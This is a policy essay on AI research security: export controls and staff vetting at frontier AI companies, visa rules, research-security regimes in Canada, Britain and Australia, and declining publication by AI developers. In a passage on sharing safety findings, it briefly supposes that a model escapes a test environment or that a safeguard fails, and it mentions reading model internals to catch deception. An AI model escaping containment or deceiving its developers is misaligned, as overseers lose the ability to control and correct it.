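The 70 per cent figure is more than three years old. It also overstates how many people an export control could affect, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, whom export law treats like other Americans. Frontier companies do not publish how many foreign persons they employ, but the share is probably large enough that a ban on foreign staff would badly damage the companies it was meant to protect.

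Before the executive order of June 2026, the administration discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea when companies objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. A presidential memorandum that month offered AI companies the government's help with vetting their staff.

### Licences, vetting and visas

Defence and semiconductor companies have long managed foreign employees through technology control plans, which set out who may see what. Just Security wants AI companies to do the same, with checks that depend on how much damage a person could do:

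- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test them for weapons and hacking knowledge, would undergo a review of their foreign travel, contacts and finances.
- The few who could copy the weights or disable the safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

Companies would also have to log employees' prompts to a model and its outputs. A model can generate controlled information that no file contains, so a record of opened files would miss it.

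Some employees would still need licences. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. BIS has exceptions for some technology and some partner countries' nationals, but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The separate American rules for military technology are stricter, and the policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company might therefore have to exclude staff who are Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

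Vetting people by their access is better than excluding them by nationality, but it is not entirely neutral, because a researcher whose parents live in Shanghai has close foreign contacts without having done anything suspicious. A single check at hiring would also miss people who change later. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying its confidential AI files in 2022.

California law requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on a job candidate to disclose the inquiry and let the candidate ask for a copy, which is awkward if the report concerns possible espionage. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would solve the employer's problem, but an innocent employee might never learn why they were denied a promotion.

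Visa rules can keep a foreign researcher out of the United States. Companies mostly use the H-1B visa, which Congress generally caps at 85,000 new visas a year, or the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no cap. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions for people outside the country, initially for one year. Frontier AI companies can afford this fee more easily than universities.

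The employer must certify on the petition for either visa whether the worker will need a deemed-export licence. A worker with a green card does not need the licence, but Congress limits how many green cards can go to people born in any one country each year. Applicants born in India or China often wait many years longer than those born in Germany. Two engineers doing the same job can therefore have different access to controlled work partly because of where they were born.

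The administration has shown little interest in changing visa rules to attract AI researchers. At a July 2025 event, when asked about recruiting the best of them, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios talked mostly about electricians and other skilled trades. He endorsed attracting top scientists but proposed no visa reform, Lawfare reports.

### From secret research to suspect partners

NSDD-189 focused mainly on whether research was secret, but federal agencies increasingly consider who else is taking part. In July 2026 the NSF moved from approving work with restricted Chinese institutions case by case to banning it entirely, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. The ban also covers those institutions' employees.

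In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, to review their foreign ties. They could lose federal funding over connections to certain institutions in China, Russia or Iran (Combs and Ruthven, 2026, *Pentagon orders security review of 30 universities*). By October some were cutting ties (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

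The fundamental research exclusion does not protect researchers from these measures, because they work through funding rather than export licences. A professor who may legally collaborate with a listed Chinese university on deception research can still lose an NSF grant for doing so.

In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) argues that sweeping restrictions push talent elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. Simon would keep education and fundamental research open by default and protect clearly defined sensitive fields. The NSF's ban applies to listed institutions and their staff, so it is narrower than an exclusion by nationality. But it treats a project on crop diseases much like one on missile guidance if the same institution is involved.

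### Research security in Canada, Britain and Australia

Since May 2024, Canada's federal research councils have refused grants for work that aims to advance a sensitive technology, including AI, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with or supported by a listed foreign institution. The first list had just over 100 institutions, mostly in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. The rule applies regardless of nationality, so it excludes a Canadian professor with a second post at a listed university but not a Chinese student with no such tie. It covers only work with federal grants, so the professor could do the same research with a company's money.

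Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, Britain requires foreign postgraduates and researchers in certain sensitive subjects to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. Officials consider the applicant's background and the planned research. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and a few other countries are exempt.

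No one can tell from the certificate what a student will do two years later, so Britain relies heavily on universities to manage that risk. Its security agencies' Trusted Research guidance, first published in 2019, advises academics to find out who funds a partner, consider how a foreign army might use the work and restrict access to sensitive data. The guidance is voluntary, although export and investment laws still apply.

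Australia has gone furthest in using criminal law. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created three offences, which have applied since March 2025. Without a permit or an exception, it is now a crime to:

- supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia;
- pass on certain controlled goods or technology abroad after they have left Australia;
- provide foreign persons with services related to military goods, such as training or repairs.

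The maximum prison sentence is ten years. The first two offences resemble the American rules on deemed exports and re-exports. But an Australian researcher may share technology within Australia with citizens or permanent residents of 25 listed countries, including Canada, Japan and Germany.

Australia also exempts fundamental research. Its definition excludes research whose publication is restricted for defence or security reasons but does not mention commercial restrictions, so a developer's commercial veto over a paper would probably put the exemption at less risk there than in the United States.

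The stricter controls helped Australia get easier trade with its AUKUS partners. Since September 2024, Australia, Britain and the United States have let eligible organisations in the three countries exchange much of their controlled technology without individual licences. The American exemption for military technology covers only approved users and excludes a list of especially sensitive items. Australia's government expected the arrangement to remove the need for about 900 export permits a year, for trade worth A$5 billion.

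Japan is on Australia's list of 25 countries but outside the AUKUS arrangement. A researcher may therefore show controlled technology to a Japanese colleague in Sydney without a permit, but generally needs a permit to send it to Tokyo.

The arrangement has made little difference to frontier models. The American control list had no entry for weights, so there was no routine licence to remove. The arrangement also did not protect Britons and Australians from the June order.

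### Whether frontier companies publish less

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size, the main sources of its training data and the amount of computing used. It left such details out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though its compilers had also revised the criteria.

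John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion by 2025. Over half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author, according to the Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu, 2026). OpenAI received nearly 40 per cent of the citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

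This is evidence that the companies publish little, but not that they publish less than before. The study also omits blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work. Some results can be checked without a paper. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5 to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials (Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). Other mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculation, but they cannot check a claim that a secret training method makes a model safer.

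Frontier AI companies seem to disclose less than they once did about how they build models. They still publish a good deal about their models' performance and unwanted behavior, and California now requires some of this disclosure.

Commercial incentives explain most of the change. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told Xu's newspaper that drug companies can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta pointed to Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the architecture, but nobody paid to use it. Companies often withhold harmless facts as well as dangerous methods. If security were the main reason for secrecy, they would readily publish the harmless facts, such as where they got their training data.

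Security does explain some important decisions to withhold research. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They named the standards that remained safe but withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

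The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The article also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports of a pause.

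Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under NSDD-189, an agency that wants to control federally funded research is supposed to classify it, so the researchers know whether their work is restricted. Private requests to companies do not provide the same clarity.

### Openness, rivals and outside checking

Publication helps rivals, but they often catch up without it, as they did with reasoning models. Secrecy therefore usually only delays them.

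The time gained by keeping research secret is valuable if people use it to repair something. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and other organisations need time to do the same. By contrast, keeping a profitable training technique secret mostly benefits its owner.

The two companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to continue the research, but not necessarily to publish the results immediately.

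Secrecy also makes safety research harder and limits the public's ability to check a company's claims. Academics cannot repeat an experiment if they do not know how a company trained the model, and evaluators who need the company's approval to publish may be unable to warn anyone. Secrecy may also hurt recruitment, because scientists build careers on published work, but the evidence for this is weaker. Frontier companies attract excellent researchers despite their secrecy, and a high salary can make up for having fewer publications.

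### Sharing safety findings without the methods

One compromise is to share safety findings while withholding methods that make models more capable. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities. The December statement on cryptography took a similar approach in public. It identified what organisations should replace without explaining how to exploit it, but adversaries now know that the weaknesses exist and are worth looking for.

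The compromise works best for results. A company can report that its model escaped a test environment, or that a safeguard failed, without revealing how it trained the model. Safety methods are harder to separate from methods that make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes. It then became one of the main techniques for making chatbots good enough to sell. A way to read a model's internal activity might likewise help a developer both catch deception and build a more capable model.

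Before publishing a method, a company could ask what it would let a competent rival do that the rival cannot do already, instead of relying on the label "safety". If the method would add very little, the company can publish it in full. If it would add a great deal, the company can publish the finding and let a few independent researchers examine the method in confidence.

Export law complicates sharing findings in confidence across borders. A finding that an American company publishes is generally outside the export rules, and one that it shares only with Americans in the United States is not an export. Neither of these applies to a finding the company gives in confidence to Britain's AI Security Institute. Most such findings need no licence today, but tests of a model's weapons knowledge can produce controlled information. Companies would have more reason to share sensitive findings with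 allied testers if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in advance which ones they could send.
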